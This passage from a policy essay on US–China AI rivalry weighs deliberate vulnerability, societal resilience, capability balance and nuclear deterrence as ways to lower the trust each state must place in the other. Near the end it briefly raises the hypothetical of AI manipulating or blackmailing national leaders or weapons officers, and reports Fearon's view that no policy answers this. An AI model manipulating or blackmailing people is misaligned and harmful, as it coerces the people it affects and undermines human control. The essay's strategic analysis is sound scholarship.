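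A state can also reassure its rivals by leaving itself open to retaliation, which does not require them to judge its models. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left their cities exposed to each other's nuclear weapons. Neither had to believe the other was peaceful, because each could see that the other could not attack without being destroyed in return.

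In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers whether the United States could leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable for the same reason. China could then accept an American lead more calmly, knowing it could damage the data centres if the United States turned aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

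This would be hard to arrange. American AI is spread across many sites and several private companies, and Congress would probably object to leaving them exposed to China. The threatened damage would also have to outweigh whatever the United States could gain by aggression. A few nuclear warheads can do that much harm, but the loss of some data centres might not. Mueller adds that a state cannot both protect its AI fully to discourage attack and leave it vulnerable to reassure others. Weak computer security would be an especially poor way to reassure China, because criminals could exploit it too.

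### Making mistakes survivable

A government that can survive an attack can also survive being wrong about its rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* builds a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium around this idea. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would improve their intelligence about AI. The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to damage, with better computer security, protected power grids, spare capacity and plans for working through a disaster.

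Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. The two sides avoided nuclear war because each could retaliate after being attacked, which made striking first pointless. Under MAIM, countries would constantly consider striking first, based on poor information about each other's laboratories. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is wrong and progress is sudden, a resilient country would still be better prepared than a fragile one, but the promises of restraint he proposes would be much harder to keep.

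*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to human-level AI turns out and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

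Resilience largely avoids the problem that one model can serve both peace and war, because it does not require anyone to know what a foreign model is for. A state can start building resilience without an agreement or inspectors. Resilience also helps most against cyberattacks, which give the least warning. A hospital that has repaired its software and can run for a week without its network is in less danger from a foreign model, whatever that model is used for.

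Some kinds of protection could alarm a rival, though. Repairing a hospital's software threatens nobody, but a defence that could stop most Chinese missiles would weaken China's ability to retaliate. The counters in the Rideout strategy could raise the same problem, since a system that disables enemy drones in defence might also clear the way for an attack. Governments that want to reassure each other should therefore start with civilian systems and with measures that only help a country recover.

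### Preserving a balance

If no country gets far ahead, rivals have less need to trust each other. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap matters, not who reaches superintelligence first. A country that got there a week later, with models almost as good, would be in little danger of losing its independence. Like Mueller, he thinks China may be content to follow closely behind.

A balance is hard to maintain on purpose. Neither side can measure the gap well, and tests such as the one in which Kimi K3 trailed the American models cover only particular skills. Even if both governments want to stay even, caution may lead each to aim to be slightly ahead. The leader also has to tolerate the follower's progress, and American chip policy shows little sign of such tolerance. CNAS recommends that Washington keep American technology from helping China's AI and hold an exercise on when it might intervene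 to stop China from developing human-level AI. But it also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first, and doing so would help restore the balance.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, gives reasons for the United States to worry less about the gap. They favour restraint in foreign policy, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. In their view, a Chinese lead would matter only if it were large enough to undermine American security, and nuclear weapons make this unlikely. The United States could then rely more on trade and diplomacy and less on economic punishment.

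Restraint of this kind could reassure China because outsiders can count bases, troops and military operations without examining any model. It also limits a government more than a speech does, since a government that has brought its forces home cannot immediately use them abroad. But the essay cites overseas raids and threats to seize land during the first year of President Trump's second term. It also expresses hope that drones will let the United States cut personnel without losing fighting power, so a smaller army would not necessarily be less dangerous to China. The next president could also change course, as with other promises.

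### Why nuclear deterrence lowers the amount of trust required

How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what could happen to it if the reassurance proved false. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let one country conquer another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, China does not have to rely on American assurances for its survival.

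Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Today its nuclear missiles protect it from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side shows how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. The weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. An economy that AI had made enormously rich would not change this.

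To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched or stop nearly all of them afterwards. For a first strike to succeed, the state would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons and hit them at about the same time, getting thousands of steps right without a rehearsal.

Suppose the plan had only 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success. The chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 99.99% chance at each step, it would rise to about 90%, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that a step fails and the defender can fire back. The defender can also make the steps harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

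Fearon thinks stopping the missiles after launch would be at least as difficult. An enemy could send missiles that change direction unpredictably, or surround the real ones with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling a small bomb into a port. Russian worries about American missile defence and America's withdrawal from the 1972 treaty seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could avoid such defences.

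In the model of preventive attack, a secure nuclear force lowers both the chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage and the damage the rival could do with a smaller one. Modest signals of restraint may then be enough to prevent a war. Fearon's argument offers much less reassurance about espionage, sabotage or attempts to turn a country's people against each other. It also offers little reassurance about disputed territory that neither side would risk its cities to hold, or to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Those countries still need to know what a powerful neighbour intends to do with its AI.

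The argument could fail in several ways. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders, or the officers who control its weapons. He considers such AI fanciful, and warns that no policy can protect people if AI may be imagined to have any ability. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that governments cannot stake their survival on the hope that AI companies are wrong about how fast AI will progress. One country might also get better at finding its rival's submarines or mobile missiles before the rival could adapt. Fearon thinks that a planned attack would still be unlikely, but that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike.

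A country with fewer or less well-hidden weapons is more exposed to a sudden advance than Fearon's well-prepared state, so Chinese military researchers' fears about American AI matter. Delaney is fairly sceptical that an early superintelligence could disable an entire arsenal, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an ingenious attempt. But Chinese leaders would have to believe this too to be reassured. Mueller warns that governments act on what they expect AI to do, and that applies to deterrence too.

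China could reduce its dependence on American promises by adding submarines, mobile launchers and decoys. Some other ways to keep a nuclear force secure are much more dangerous. Fearon mentions hiding weapons inside the rival's territory in advance, and programming missiles to need no further contact after launch. Either might convince the United States that a first strike would fail, but a hidden bomb could fall into the wrong hands, and nobody could recall a missile launched by mistake.
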